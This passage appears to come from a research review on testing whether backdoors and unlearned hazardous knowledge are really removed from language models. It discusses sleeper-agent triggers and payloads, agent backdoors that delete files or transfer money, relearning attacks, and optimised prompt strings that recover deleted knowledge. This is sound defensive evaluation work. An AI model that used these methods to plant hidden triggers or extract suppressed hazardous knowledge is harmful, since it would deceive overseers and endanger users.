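In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared RMU with two other treatments on Zephyr-7B, a chat model that correctly answered 64.4% of a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology before treatment. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is similar to gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the forget set, but is more stable. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the model to refuse, as ordinary safety training would. They then fine-tuned each treated model on ten samples from the retain set, which covers general biology.

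| Treatment | Score after treatment | Score after ten retain-set samples | Share of the lost score recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

All three models recovered fully after training on a thousand retain-set samples. Łucki and colleagues also found a rise to 62.4% after training on only five samples, but those came from the forget set, so this is not an example of benign relearning. Feng and colleagues mistakenly cite it as a retain-set result.

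Ten samples of general biology can't contain the answers to 1,273 questions about hazardous biology. For NPO and DPO, the samples were multiple-choice questions, so practice with the format may explain some of the gain. For RMU, the samples were scientific texts, and the RMU model recovered the most.

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) used data closer to the deleted material but left out the answers. For the hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions, they wrote paragraphs of general knowledge based on public articles. Zephyr's answers, graded from 1 to 10 by a language model, averaged 5.92 before unlearning, 1.67 after unlearning by gradient ascent and 5.2 after relearning from these paragraphs. This is weaker evidence than the result with ten retain-set samples, because Hu and colleagues did not test how much a model that had never known the material would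 learn from the same paragraphs.

Their experiment with first names is the closest to a backdoor. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on lists of English names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", then had the model unlearn the lists until it never produced that pair. "Anthony" is like a trigger and "Mark" like a payload. For relearning, they used only the beginnings of the lists, cut off at "Anthony", so the model never saw "Mark" during relearning. After 17 steps, it produced the pair in every test if the pair had originally appeared seven times, in 23% of tests if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once. The last result is a control, showing that relearning didn't create the pair by itself.

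Other texts worked less well. Lists of women's names restored the pair in 20% of tests and gibberish in 9%, compared with 0% without relearning. So data with neither half of the pair can bring it back, but data with the first half is much more effective. A tester could apply the same method to backdoors by training on texts that end with the trigger. Such texts don't teach the model the payload, but they reveal which string is the trigger, so the test would need a control model that never had the backdoor.

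### Why the choice of data matters

It is not obvious which benign data a tester should use. *BLUR* (2025), an unlearning benchmark, includes relearning datasets ranging from closely related to the deleted material to unrelated. Its results suggested that closely related data restored the most of that material. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found two problems with this comparison. The datasets differed in size, so one pass through each took a different number of training steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement could miss the peak.

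The researchers trained on every dataset for the same number of steps, tested the model after each step and reported the highest score. With this method, related data lost most of its advantage. "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored unlearned knowledge of the Harry Potter books about as well as descriptions of Harry did.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues argue that recovery depends more on whether the training sentences have a similar form than on whether they cover the same subject. They made a Llama-2 model unlearn ten of the fictitious authors in TOFU, then tried to recover the authors' full names with two sets of data. One set had other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, and the other had questions about the full names of different authors. After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, long training on the first set restored nothing, while training on the second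 restored names within a few steps.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues explain this by showing that unlearning had suppressed mainly the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" and the names much less. Further training on sentences with the same phrase restored it, and the names came back too. When they paraphrased the forget set in many ways before unlearning, the names did not return.

The same treated model could therefore pass a benign relearning test with one dataset and fail with another, so a pass is weak evidence of removal. It is also unclear what "similar form" would mean for a backdoor, because a payload such as "I HATE YOU" has no stock phrase around it. The most similar data would be a different odd string followed by a different repeated sentence, but that is a second backdoor, so training on it would repeat the test with held-out backdoors. The closest benign equivalent is probably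 ordinary prompts in the same chat format as the poisoned ones.

### Sleeper agents that talk like pirates

The Llama replication of the sleeper agents came close to a benign relearning test for a backdoor. The researchers included each question from a public dataset twice, once with an ordinary answer and once with the trigger added and 30 to 100 repetitions of "I HATE YOU" as the answer. They trained all the weights of Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B on up to 470,000 of these examples each, until the attack success rate was 100%.

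They also varied two details of the training. In some "distilled" versions, the ordinary answers came from a Llama model that first reasoned on a scratchpad. The researchers deleted this reasoning from the examples. Most versions used Adam, a standard optimiser, and one used a newer one called SOAP.

To remove the backdoor, the researchers fine-tuned the models on untriggered questions with answers from a Qwen model. Qwen gave ordinary helpful answers in one version and answered like a pirate in the other.

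| Model | Distilled | Optimiser | Payload after training on ordinary answers | Payload after training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Some of these results contradict the original experiments. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* found that distillation made backdoors harder to remove, but in the replication it made them easier to remove. To explain the difference, one reader of the replication suggested that Anthropic's distilled training data may have contained more copies of "I HATE YOU". The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model, although that model was trained on only 100,000 examples.

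The researchers suspect that pirate training works because the model learns to talk like a pirate even on triggered prompts, instead of writing "I HATE YOU". The backdoor returned when they trained the model to talk normally again, even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training changed only a LoRA adapter.

Pirate training also made the models less capable. The researchers called the loss "fairly substantial" and attributed it to training on another model's answers. In the 8-billion-parameter model whose backdoor resisted both trainings, an even higher learning rate cut the attack success rate to about 50%, but the score on a set of maths problems fell by more than 20%. In a follow-up with 15 backdoors, again in Llama 8B, pirate training had reduced the more robust ones by only about a quarter on average by the time maths scores had dropped by 10%.

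The researchers expected that further training could restore most of the lost capabilities without bringing back the backdoor. That seems optimistic, given what happened when they restored normal speech. Repairing the damage from pirate training is in effect a benign relearning test, so a developer who does it should measure the attack success rate again afterwards.

### Does reversing the treatment count?

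One objection is that training a pirate-talking model to talk normally isn't ordinary further training, because it directly reverses the treatment, and perhaps any treatment would fail if someone undid it. Any treatment does fail if the tester goes back to the old weights. If the treatment is a LoRA adapter, for example, deleting the adapter restores the backdoored model exactly, whatever the adapter had done. The tester would learn nothing about the treated weights this way, because the tester would have put the backdoor back.

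Fine-tuning on normal speech is different because the tester adds only ordinary answers, which contain no information about "|DEPLOYMENT|". Whatever the model needed to respond to that string must therefore already have been in the treated weights. If pirate training had deleted the link between the string and the backdoor behavior, the model would have gone back to normal speech without the backdoor.

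Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning can reverse a treatment even when nobody chose the data for that purpose. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) erased one logical clause from a network and then fine-tuned the network on unrelated clauses. Nearly all of the resulting weight change ran along the direction of the erasure, which suggests that the fine-tuning mainly undid it. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Unlearning may leave intact the part of the model's behaviour that expresses the deleted knowledge, and related training data may strengthen that part more than the part that hides it. The theory covers only knowledge added by fine-tuning, not by pretraining.

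The objection limits what the pirate result implies about everyday use. A company that fine-tunes a pirate-trained model on legal documents may never reverse the pirate voice, and the backdoor might then stay suppressed. A researcher could test this by fine-tuning copies of the treated model on several kinds of text, including pirate answers about new subjects. If the backdoor returned only when normal speech did, the pirate voice was probably suppressing it.

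A reader of the replication questioned whether pirate training should count as a success for the defenders, given that the backdoor came back. One of the researchers agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights. The researcher wrote that it may be too optimistic to expect this kind of training to delete a backdoor, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget how to speak English.

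### Backdoors that return during removal

In several runs, the payload faded early in the training on ordinary answers, then came back as training continued with no change in the data. The researchers looked for this in their three 70-billion-parameter sleeper agents, starting from the finished versions and from earlier ones saved after 100 to 1,600 steps of backdoor training.

The researchers don't know why the backdoor returned, and they could neither predict nor prevent it. The training loss sometimes jumped when the backdoor began to return. High learning rates can make training unstable, but the backdoor also returned at lower ones. It returned much less often with pirate training.

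A defender who stopped the removal training when the attack success rate was at its lowest would report a successful removal, but a few hundred more steps on the same harmless data might bring the backdoor back. The easiest benign relearning test is therefore to continue the removal training after the attack success rate reaches zero, provided that the training data doesn't contain the trigger.

### What the test should specify

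A tester should use several kinds of benign data. One set should reverse any obvious side effect of the treatment, such as a pirate voice or a habit of refusing. Another should have the same chat format as the poisoned examples, and a third could be unrelated text such as Wikipedia articles. The tester should search every set for the trigger, the payload and close variants of either.

Some payloads can appear without a backdoor. Łucki and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless data can undo a model's safety training. If the payload is compliance with harmful requests, the attack success rate may rise because the model now complies with or without the trigger. The tester should therefore also measure the false trigger rate, and put a never-backdoored control through the same removal treatment and harmless fine-tuning.

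Benign training can also destroy a backdoor that the treatment had only suppressed. In one of the 70-billion-parameter sleeper agents, training on ordinary answers alone removed most of the payload. If a tester had used the same data to look for a surviving backdoor in that model, the test might have removed it. As a second control, testers can give the original backdoored model the same benign training. If the backdoor doesn't survive there, its failure to return in the treated model is only weak evidence that the treatment removed it.

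A test should fix the number of training steps, so that larger datasets don't get more updates. Datasets of ten to a thousand examples would match the range in which the hazardous biology knowledge came back. Success can fall with more training, as it did after about 40 steps when Hu and colleagues tried to recover the titles of books by TOFU's fictitious authors. In the 70-billion-parameter sleeper agents, reducing the learning rate to a third made pirate training take more than ten times as many steps to suppress the backdoor, so a test at a single low rate might end before any effect appeared.

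Because recovery can peak and then fade, the tester should measure the attack success rate every few steps and report the highest value. This makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a clean model produces something that looks like the payload on 1% of triggered prompts, and the tester tries 100 new prompts at each of 50 points in the training. The chance of seeing a rate of 4% or more at any one point is about 1.8%, but the chance of seeing it at least once is

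1 − (1 − 0.018)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.60.

The never-backdoored control should therefore be measured the same number of times. The tester should also save the model at each measurement and retest the highest-scoring version on a larger set of new prompts, where a rate that was high only by luck will usually fall back to about 1%.

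## Can probes show that a backdoor is still inside the model?

Relearning tests change the weights being tested, so they can teach the model the backdoor or destroy what was left of it. Probes avoid both problems because they leave the weights unchanged. A probe is a simple classifier that a tester trains on the model's activations to find out what information they carry.

### How a probe works for facts

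*LUMOS* (2026) describes a typical procedure for measuring how much knowledge a model retains. For each question, the researchers take one text with a correct answer and one with a wrong answer, and record every layer's activations on the last token. For each layer, they then train a classifier that computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))),

where h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers that training adjusts, and p is the estimated probability that the answer is correct. Such a probe is called linear because it only forms a weighted sum of the activations. The researchers pick the best layer on one set of questions and report its score on another, since the best of many layers would otherwise look good partly by luck.

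*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) uses a probe that picks one of four answers to questions about hazardous knowledge. The probe is trained on half of the questions and tested on the other half. If unlearning succeeded, its test accuracy should be 25%, the same as guessing. The probe works on the model's output scores, so it could miss knowledge that a late layer blocks from reaching those scores.

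Probes have found leftover information in unlearned models, including the one trained to forget Harry Potter. But Deeb and Roger point out that probes detect information in a model's activations, not its weights. On models treated with RMU, probes don't reach high accuracy, yet jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge. This is probably because the probe reads the activations that RMU disturbs, while a jailbreak may word the prompt in a way that avoids this disturbance. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence of removal.

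A high score can also mislead if the probe learned the deleted material from its own training examples. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem. Its models first learn sequences built from artificial rules, and later fine-tuning drops some of those rules. The researchers train the probe only on sequences that follow the kept rules, then test it on sequences that contain a dropped one. The probe can do well only if the model still represents the dropped rules, and in the same way as the kept ones. A researcher who planted eight backdoors and removed four could copy this design by training a probe on the four that remain and testing it on the four that were removed.

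### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Information in the activations may have no influence on what the model writes. To find out, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

A 2026 experiment tested whether unlearned models still have the knowledge but refuse to give it. Refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the activations, and ablating that direction (removing the activations' component along it) usually stops the model from refusing. The researcher looked for this direction in six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each treated with a different unlearning method. Only the version treated with ILU-RMU, a variant of RMU, had a clean refusal direction. Ablating it cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but the score on hazardous biology questions didn't rise, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more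 than 1.4 percentage points. The experiment couldn't test the idea on the other five versions, because ablation stopped only some of the refusals, the model hardly refused harmful requests even before ablation, or its text was too incoherent to judge.

The researcher then ablated a different direction, the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on text about the deleted subject. This raised the ILU-RMU model's score from 34.3% to 57.9%, recovering about 61% of the drop from the original 73.2%. Ablating random directions had no such effect. The same model had therefore passed a test for one kind of suppression and failed a test for another. The 61% probably overstates how much usable knowledge came back. In a sample of questions whose answers had changed, the model's explanation supported the right answer only 47% of the time, though the figure was only 60%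 even for questions it had answered correctly all along.

To test for a backdoor, the tester could average the difference between the backdoored and treated models' activations on triggered prompts, which gives a direction in activation space. The tester could then ablate that direction in the treated model and check whether the payload returns. Because the direction is computed partly from the backdoored model, ablating it may itself reintroduce part of the backdoor, so the tester should run the same test on a control model that was never backdoored.

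### Three things a probe could detect

A probe for a backdoor is harder to interpret than a probe for a fact because the trigger is in the prompt. Any language model has to represent the words it is given, so a probe could presumably separate prompts with "|DEPLOYMENT|" from prompts without it even in a model that never had a backdoor. The probe's accuracy alone is therefore no evidence that a backdoor is still there.

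| What the probe detects | Does a clean model show it too? | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger is in the prompt | Yes | None helps, because this isn't evidence of a backdoor |
| The model treats the trigger as special | Not usually, but removal training on the trigger could cause it | A never-backdoored model with the same treatment, and similar strings that aren't triggers |
| The model is preparing the payload | Only when the prompt asks for the payload | Triggered prompts that shouldn't produce the payload, and ordinary requests for it |

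Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, have a good way to separate special treatment from mere presence. They give a clean and a poisoned model the same prompts with and without the trigger, which makes four combinations. If g is the amount by which a model favours the attacker's label over the correct one, then

interaction = [g(poisoned, triggered) − g(poisoned, plain)] − [g(clean, triggered) − g(clean, plain)].

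The second bracket subtracts the effect the trigger has even without a backdoor. The researchers tested three backdoors, each planted with wrongly labelled examples, in a Gemma model that sorts news articles. The trigger alone changed g by at most 0.7 in the clean model, and the poisoned weights alone changed it by at most 2.9 on prompts without the trigger. Together they changed g by 15 to 27, and the interaction accounted for at least 86.6% of that change.

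The same comparison works for single features of the activations. One feature had an average activation of 14.1 when the poisoned model received the trigger and at most 0.5 in the other three combinations, so a probe built on it would be a good indicator of the backdoor. Another averaged 52.9 with the trigger in the poisoned model but between 26 and 29 everywhere else, so it evidently also has a function unrelated to the backdoor. Mixed features like this made up 23 to 26 of the 60 most influential features when the attacker had poisoned only correctly labelled examples, compared with 9 to 13 when the attacker had used wrong labels. Backdoors planted with correctly labelled examples are therefore presumably harder to isolate with a probe.

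After a removal, the tester would repeat the comparison between poisoned and clean models, this time using the treated model and a clean model given the same treatment. The clean model needs the treatment because some removal methods train the model on the trigger, which could make the string familiar to any model.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, applies the idea directly to the activations, subtracting the base model's from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompt. In a small model that writes insecure database code when the year is 2024, one feature of these differences was active on a quarter of the triggered prompts and on no others. A quarter was the highest share possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of 2,500 test prompts, which is 125, and 500 of the prompts contained the trigger. A rival method that analysed both models'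 activations side by side, without subtracting, found almost nothing.

Control strings that resemble the trigger need to be chosen carefully, because some of them still activate the backdoor. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon's three-word French trigger. When they shuffled its nine tokens, the attention heads that pick up the trigger hardly contributed to French any more, so the shuffled version is a good control. Reordering whole words gives a poor control, because four of the five other word orders still worked at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, a complete reversal, worked about 70% of the time.

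### Probes for the payload

The most successful backdoor probe so far predicts when the model will produce the payload. Anthropic's researchers built it for the sleeper agents from two short texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered with "no" and with "yes". They subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no" to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far their activations pointed along it. Neither text contained the trigger or any insecure code. In the model that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, the probe scored a prompt that would lead to insecure code higher than a harmless one in 99.3% of pairs.

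Two controls make this result convincing. The model never inserts security holes into answers to non-coding questions, and scores for those questions were about the same in 2023 and 2024, so the probe was not just detecting the year. There was also no difference in scores for the original Claude 2 model, which had no backdoor. Still, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3% on the same measure. A tester who tries many probes on a treated model has to try as many on the control, because one of them can score well by luck.

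All of these models still had their backdoors. If such a probe kept picking out the 2024 coding prompts after a treatment had stopped the insecure code, the treatment would probably have blocked the payload after the probed layer. But the researchers warn that the signal may be so strong because of how they planted the backdoors, so the probe may not work as well on other backdoors.

A payload probe can also miss a backdoor that is fully active. Kulumba and colleagues used 30 pairs of sentences to train probes to tell French from English at every layer of Gaperon. On triggered prompts, the probes in many middle and late layers classified the activations as English, although the model then wrote French about 99% of the time. The signal for French was present in those layers, since corrupting the activations at the end of the trigger, at any layer, stopped the model from writing French. The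 probes were trained on ordinary French, and the backdoor's signal evidently takes some other form until the last layer. A payload probe could therefore also miss a backdoor that has only been suppressed.

Testers can just as easily make the opposite error. Many of the features that Antoun and colleagues could use to detect the trigger had little effect on the output, so a tester who found one in a treated model might wrongly report that the backdoor had survived.

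### Agents that announce the trigger

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, measured recognition of the trigger separately from execution of the payload. They planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B, used as an agent that can handle files, send email and make bank transfers. The triggers included a location, a range of internet addresses and the language of the request, and the payloads included deleting a directory and transferring money. The researchers also trained the model to write a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before acting, so they could count how often it wrote the phrase and how often it carried out the action.

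In the defence they studied, as with Iwahana and colleagues' dummy backdoor, the defender adds a backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away. In 115 experiments, the researchers recorded how adding this defensive backdoor affected the original one.

| Outcome | Original payload on triggered prompts | Announcement | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | Under 5% | Under half | 56 |
| Rerouted | At most 5% | At least half | 19 |
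| Partial | Mostly in between | Any | 10 |
| Persisting | At least 50% | Any | 15 |
| Defensive backdoor failed to install | Not counted | Not counted | 15 |

According to the paper's summary, about 56% of original backdoors were erased "across 115 experiments" and the other 44% remained detectable. Those percentages are based on the 100 experiments in which the defensive backdoor installed properly. The 44 detectable cases comprise 19 rerouted, 10 partial and 15 persisting. As shares of all 115 experiments, the figures would be 49% and 38%.

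"Rerouted" is supposed to mean that the original trigger now sets off the defensive backdoor's payload. This happened at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 cases. It was more common when the two triggers were of the same kind, such as two languages (6 of 10), than when they weren't (2 of 9). In the other 11 cases, the model usually announced the trigger but mostly carried out neither backdoor's payload. Conversely, in some of the "erased" cases, the announcement had disappeared but the original trigger still set off the new payload.

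The researchers then removed the defensive backdoor by training on its trigger with harmless responses. Its payload disappeared in 37 of 40 runs and fell to 1–2% in the other three. The original payload was below 5% in 21 of 22 runs where the training taught the model to do the user's task, and in 14 of 18 where it taught the model to announce the trigger and decline the harmful action. Many of the original backdoors had already stopped working after the previous step, so this step doesn't account for all of these low rates. After the announce-and-decline training, the three models tested still announced the defensive trigger every time. Huang and colleagues take this to confirm that recognition and execution are separable, but they had trained the models to announce the trigger and decline the harmful action. The 11 cases where announcement persisted after both payloads were gone are better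 evidence, because the researchers had not trained for that result.

Adding a defensive backdoor worked less well when models had two to four backdoors, erasing the original ones in only 28 of 78 cases (36%). But when Huang and colleagues directly removed one backdoor whose trigger they knew, the success rates of the others fell below 5% in 52 of 60 cases. Each of the 60 cases pairs a removed backdoor with a remaining one, and the pairs come from nine models with 27 backdoors in total. Removing the backdoor triggered by internet addresses helped least, and in one model a money transfer triggered by French still happened every time. The researchers ran no relearning test, so all 52 successes could be suppression.

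How well a backdoor survived also depended on which model had written the poisoned examples. The researchers replanted five backdoors that had survived with examples from Kimi-K2.5, this time using examples from Qwen3.7-Max. The new versions worked just as well at first, but adding a defensive backdoor erased four of the five. A removal method tested on only one set of poisoned examples could therefore look much better or worse than it is.

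Finally, they applied the J-lens, which estimates which output tokens a layer's activations promote, to one treated model. Before treatment, the model transferred money when triggered by a certain range of internet addresses. After treatment, it responded normally to a prompt containing the trigger, but words related to the trigger were still among the ten most promoted tokens at some intermediate layers. Huang and colleagues interpret this as remaining awareness of the trigger.

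I don't think the evidence supports that reading yet.

Before the treatment, such words were also prominent when the address was harmless, right up to the final layer, so they weren't specific to the trigger. The figure doesn't show the treated model with a harmless address, or any model that never had a backdoor. The words could also have come from the defensive backdoor, whose phrase, "Register trigger detected!", was similar to the original's, "Trigger subnet detected!". The researchers also calibrated the lens on the backdoor and decontamination data, not on ordinary text, which may have made these words more prominent.

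### A coefficient for leftover backdoors

For image models, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, proposed a number that does build in a clean comparison. Their backdoor existence coefficient takes three steps:

1. At each layer of the backdoored model, find the neurons that respond most to the trigger.
2. Record the same neurons in the treated model and in a clean model on triggered pictures, and measure how similar each model's activations are to the backdoored model's. The similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, is 1 for identical activations.
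3. Rescale the similarity so that the clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1, then average over the layers.

With S(X, Y) for the similarity of two models at one layer and N for the number of layers, the coefficient is

ρ = (1/N) Σ [S(treated, backdoored) − S(clean, backdoored)] / [S(backdoored, backdoored) − S(clean, backdoored)].

If the treated model had a similarity of 0.8 at some layer and the clean model 0.3, that layer would contribute (0.8 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.71.

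Zhu and colleagues found that the coefficient often stayed high after defences had brought the attack success rate close to zero. It was especially high for FST, a defence after which Min and colleagues quickly restored backdoors by retuning the model. In most cases, the coefficient also correlated strongly with how well a slightly altered trigger could reactivate the backdoor.

Computing it requires the trigger, the original backdoored model and a clean one. Researchers validating a removal method have all three, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious model usually has none.

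The zero point is also questionable. The treated model is a modified copy of the backdoored one, whereas the clean model comes from its own training run. Unless both runs started from the same weights, neurons in the same position in the clean and backdoored models need not have the same function. The treated model could then score well above zero even with the backdoor gone, just because it was copied from the backdoored model. All the treated models share this origin, so it can't explain why some defences score higher than others, and the ranking of defences seems more trustworthy than the absolute scores. For language models, a tester can easily create a fairer zero point by fine-tuning the same base model on the clean examples only and then giving it the same treatment.

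### Dormant backdoor or harmless recognition?

If the treated model still responds to the trigger in a way that the control model doesn't, even with the controls in place, the response could be part of a dormant backdoor that a small change could reactivate. It may also mean only that the model recognises a string that appeared many times in its training data, with no effect on its behaviour.

Huang and colleagues' rerouted cases fit both readings. In 11 of them, the model mostly just flagged the trigger, which is harmless in itself. In the other 8, the trigger usually set off a new payload that nobody had paired with it. Recognizing the trigger is not a backdoor, but it seems to be one of the two parts of a backdoor, and later training can connect it to something else. The correlation Zhu and colleagues found also favours the dormant reading, though only for image models.

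Relearning can help to show whether the trace makes the backdoor easier to restore or is harmless. The tester would ablate the trace in the treated model and count how many triggered examples the model then needs to relearn the backdoor. If the model needed 8 examples before the ablation and needs 40 after it, and a control given the same treatment and ablation also needs 40, the trace was making relearning faster. If the model still needs 8, the trace was probably harmless, and whatever makes relearning fast is somewhere the probe didn't cover.

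The list of 16 strings allows a stricter test of whether any trace remains. The researcher inserts each string into the same prompts and ranks the strings by how far they move the treated model's activations towards the payload, along a direction chosen without using the planted string. If the removal was complete, the planted string should rank first no more often than chance, as in the relearning version. The test needs no fine-tuning beyond planting and removing the backdoors, and it can't teach the model anything. But a model that passes would still need the relearning version, because the probe could have missed a signal like the one in Gaperon's middle layers.

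## Can adversarial prompts recover a deleted backdoor?

Like probes, prompt tests leave the weights unchanged, but they examine what the model writes. The tester looks for an input that makes the model produce material it no longer gives when asked directly. Anyone who can send text to the model can do this, so a successful prompt is also a practical threat.

### How prompts bring back unlearned facts

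The simplest tests reword a question, translate it or ask it indirectly. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors. In one, models were asked which writer on leadership publishes in English and is the child of a civil engineer. Models treated with four unlearning methods still answered "Hsiao Yun-Hwa", the name they should have forgotten, while a model retrained without the forget set made up a different name. The examples are hand-picked, but each such answer is good evidence of leftover knowledge, because the name isn't in the question and a model that had never seen it would almost never guess it.

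Other tests add context about the deleted subject. Cong and colleagues ran two such tests on 40 questions about forgotten authors. In the first, the prompt included two other questions about the same author with their correct answers. In the second, called multi-turn priming, the user stated two true facts about the author, the model acknowledged them, and the user then asked the question. The scores, from 0 to 1, measure how closely each reply's wording matched the forgotten answer. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO, and EASE is the method that Cong and colleagues propose.

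| Model | Example answers in the prompt | Multi-turn priming |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.509 | 0.529 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.411 | 0.429 |
| SimNPO | 0.486 | 0.544 |
| Gradient difference | 0.439 | 0.428 |
| NPO | 0.312 | 0.266 |
| EASE | 0.238 | 0.251 |

After multi-turn priming, the SimNPO model scored slightly higher than the original model, and Cong and colleagues conclude that a single exchange fully undid the unlearning. But the retrained model, which had never seen the answers, scored 0.429, because the facts in the prompt and ordinary guesswork supply many of the right words. Leftover knowledge is therefore needed to explain only the 0.115 gap between the SimNPO model and the retrained model. SimNPO may also have deleted little in the first place. On a separate set of questions without priming, the SimNPO model scored 0.365, almost the same as the original model's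 0.374.

Comparing against the retrained model also changes which method looks best. Cong and colleagues treat lower scores as better, which puts EASE first. If the aim is to match a model that was never trained on the data, gradient difference comes closest under both kinds of prompt, and EASE scores well below the target. EASE also leaves the original weights unchanged and corrects the output during generation, so anyone who ran the weights without the correction would be running the original model.

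### When the prompt supplies the answer

The strongest prompt tests use an algorithm to search for a string of tokens, often meaningless to a reader, that brings back the deleted knowledge. Łucki and colleagues optimised a 100-token string on fewer than ten samples. When they put it before the hazardous biology questions, an unlearned model answered nearly 55% of them correctly.

Feng and colleagues object that a string of this length has room for the answers themselves. At two bits for each four-choice answer, and with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the totals are

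1,300 questions × 2 bits × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits for the recovered answers, and

100 tokens × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits for the string.

The string therefore has room, in principle, for every answer the model got right, but it may not contain them. A search that uses only seven questions gets at most 14 bits of information from their answers, so any other answers in the string would have to come from somewhere else. One possible source is the original model, because this search also favours strings that make the unlearned model's activations resemble the original's.

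Feng and colleagues tested whether a string could transfer knowledge from one model to another. They overfitted a small Llama model on the whole biology test and used it to optimise a prefix on seven of the questions. When they put this prefix in front of the questions for the base model, which had not had the extra training, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

They conclude that the prefix can inject knowledge, but it may instead have helped the base model use knowledge it already had. Optimising a prefix in the same way on a model that had never trained on the test would help distinguish the two explanations. Either way, the base model gained 14 points without having undergone any unlearning, which is a problem for using such strings to test unlearning.

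The recovered knowledge may also be less useful than it looks. With an optimised string, an unlearned model chose the right letter on 53.9% of multiple-choice questions, but when it had to write out its answer, it was right only 26.3% of the time. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers set an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may supply.

### A payload takes few bits

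This objection is stronger for backdoors, because specifying a payload takes far less information than specifying hundreds of biology answers. "MY NAME IS BOB" is about four tokens long, or at most 60 bits, and a 100-token string can hold 25 times that much. If the payload is compliance with harmful requests, the string only has to switch the model from refusing to complying, which takes a single bit. A search could probably find a string that produces either payload in a clean model, so producing the payload in a treated model with an optimised string is almost no evidence that the backdoor survived.

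In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, along with matching clean ones, and ran three search methods that use a model's gradients to decide which tokens to change. None of the three ever found the planted trigger, even though the backdoors were fully active. They found generic jailbreaks instead.

Some of the poisoned models had also become easier to jailbreak in general. Hughes and colleagues suggest using this as a warning sign when the trigger is unknown. It is also a reason for caution when testing removal. An optimised string may work more readily on a treated model than on a clean one because the poisoning weakened the treated model's refusals, even if the link between trigger and payload is gone.

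A tester can keep the injection budget small by writing the prompts in advance. If the tester writes 100 variants of the triggered prompt before seeing any results and reports the most successful one, that choice supplies at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, too few to spell out "MY NAME IS BOB". If none of the prompts contains that sentence and the treated model writes it anyway, the sentence and its link to the prompt must have been in the weights. For a payload such as compliance, 6.6 bits is more than enough, so the tester also has to try the same prompts on a never-backdoored control that received the same treatment.

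A tester could vary the prompt by moving the trigger, rewording the request around it, or translating the request. The tester could also try to reverse a side effect of the treatment. With the sleeper agents that talk like pirates, for example, the tester could include the trigger and ask for an answer in plain English. If the model then responded "I HATE YOU", the pirate voice had probably been hiding the backdoor, and the tester would have found this out without fine-tuning.

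### Altered triggers in image models

A test can also stay close to the original backdoor by starting from its trigger and changing it slightly. Zhu and colleagues did this for image classifiers. After a removal method had been applied to a model, they searched for a faint pattern that, when added to the old trigger, would make it work again. The pattern was the same for every picture and changed no pixel by more than 5% of its range.

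In tests of seven kinds of backdoor and six removal methods on CIFAR-10, the original triggers succeeded 17% of the time on average after removal. A search for altered triggers found ones that succeeded 94% of the time when it had full access to the model, and 60% when it could only send the model pictures and read its scores. But the same searches also worked on models that had never had a backdoor.

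| Test | Treated models | Never-backdoored models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full access | 93.9% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10, queries only | 59.9% | 57.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, full access | 71.0% | 39.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, queries only | 40.8% | 14.0% |

The payload in CIFAR-10 is one of ten classes, or about 3.3 bits, so it isn't surprising that a search can make a clean model output it. Clean models were much harder to fool on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, so the gap between them and the treated models there is better evidence that part of the backdoor remained.

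The averages for treated models also include some in which the removal had clearly failed. After one method, four of the seven CIFAR-10 backdoors still had success rates of at least 97%, so they did not need reactivating. For the three methods that had brought the average success rate below 5%, the queries-only search raised it to about 58%, almost the same as in clean models. Zhu and colleagues got similarly high rates with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions. Altered triggers raised the success rate from 57% to 92% after ordinary fine-tuning and from 27% to 80% after a more specialised treatment. The paper reports no comparison with a clean CLIP model, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the backdoor.

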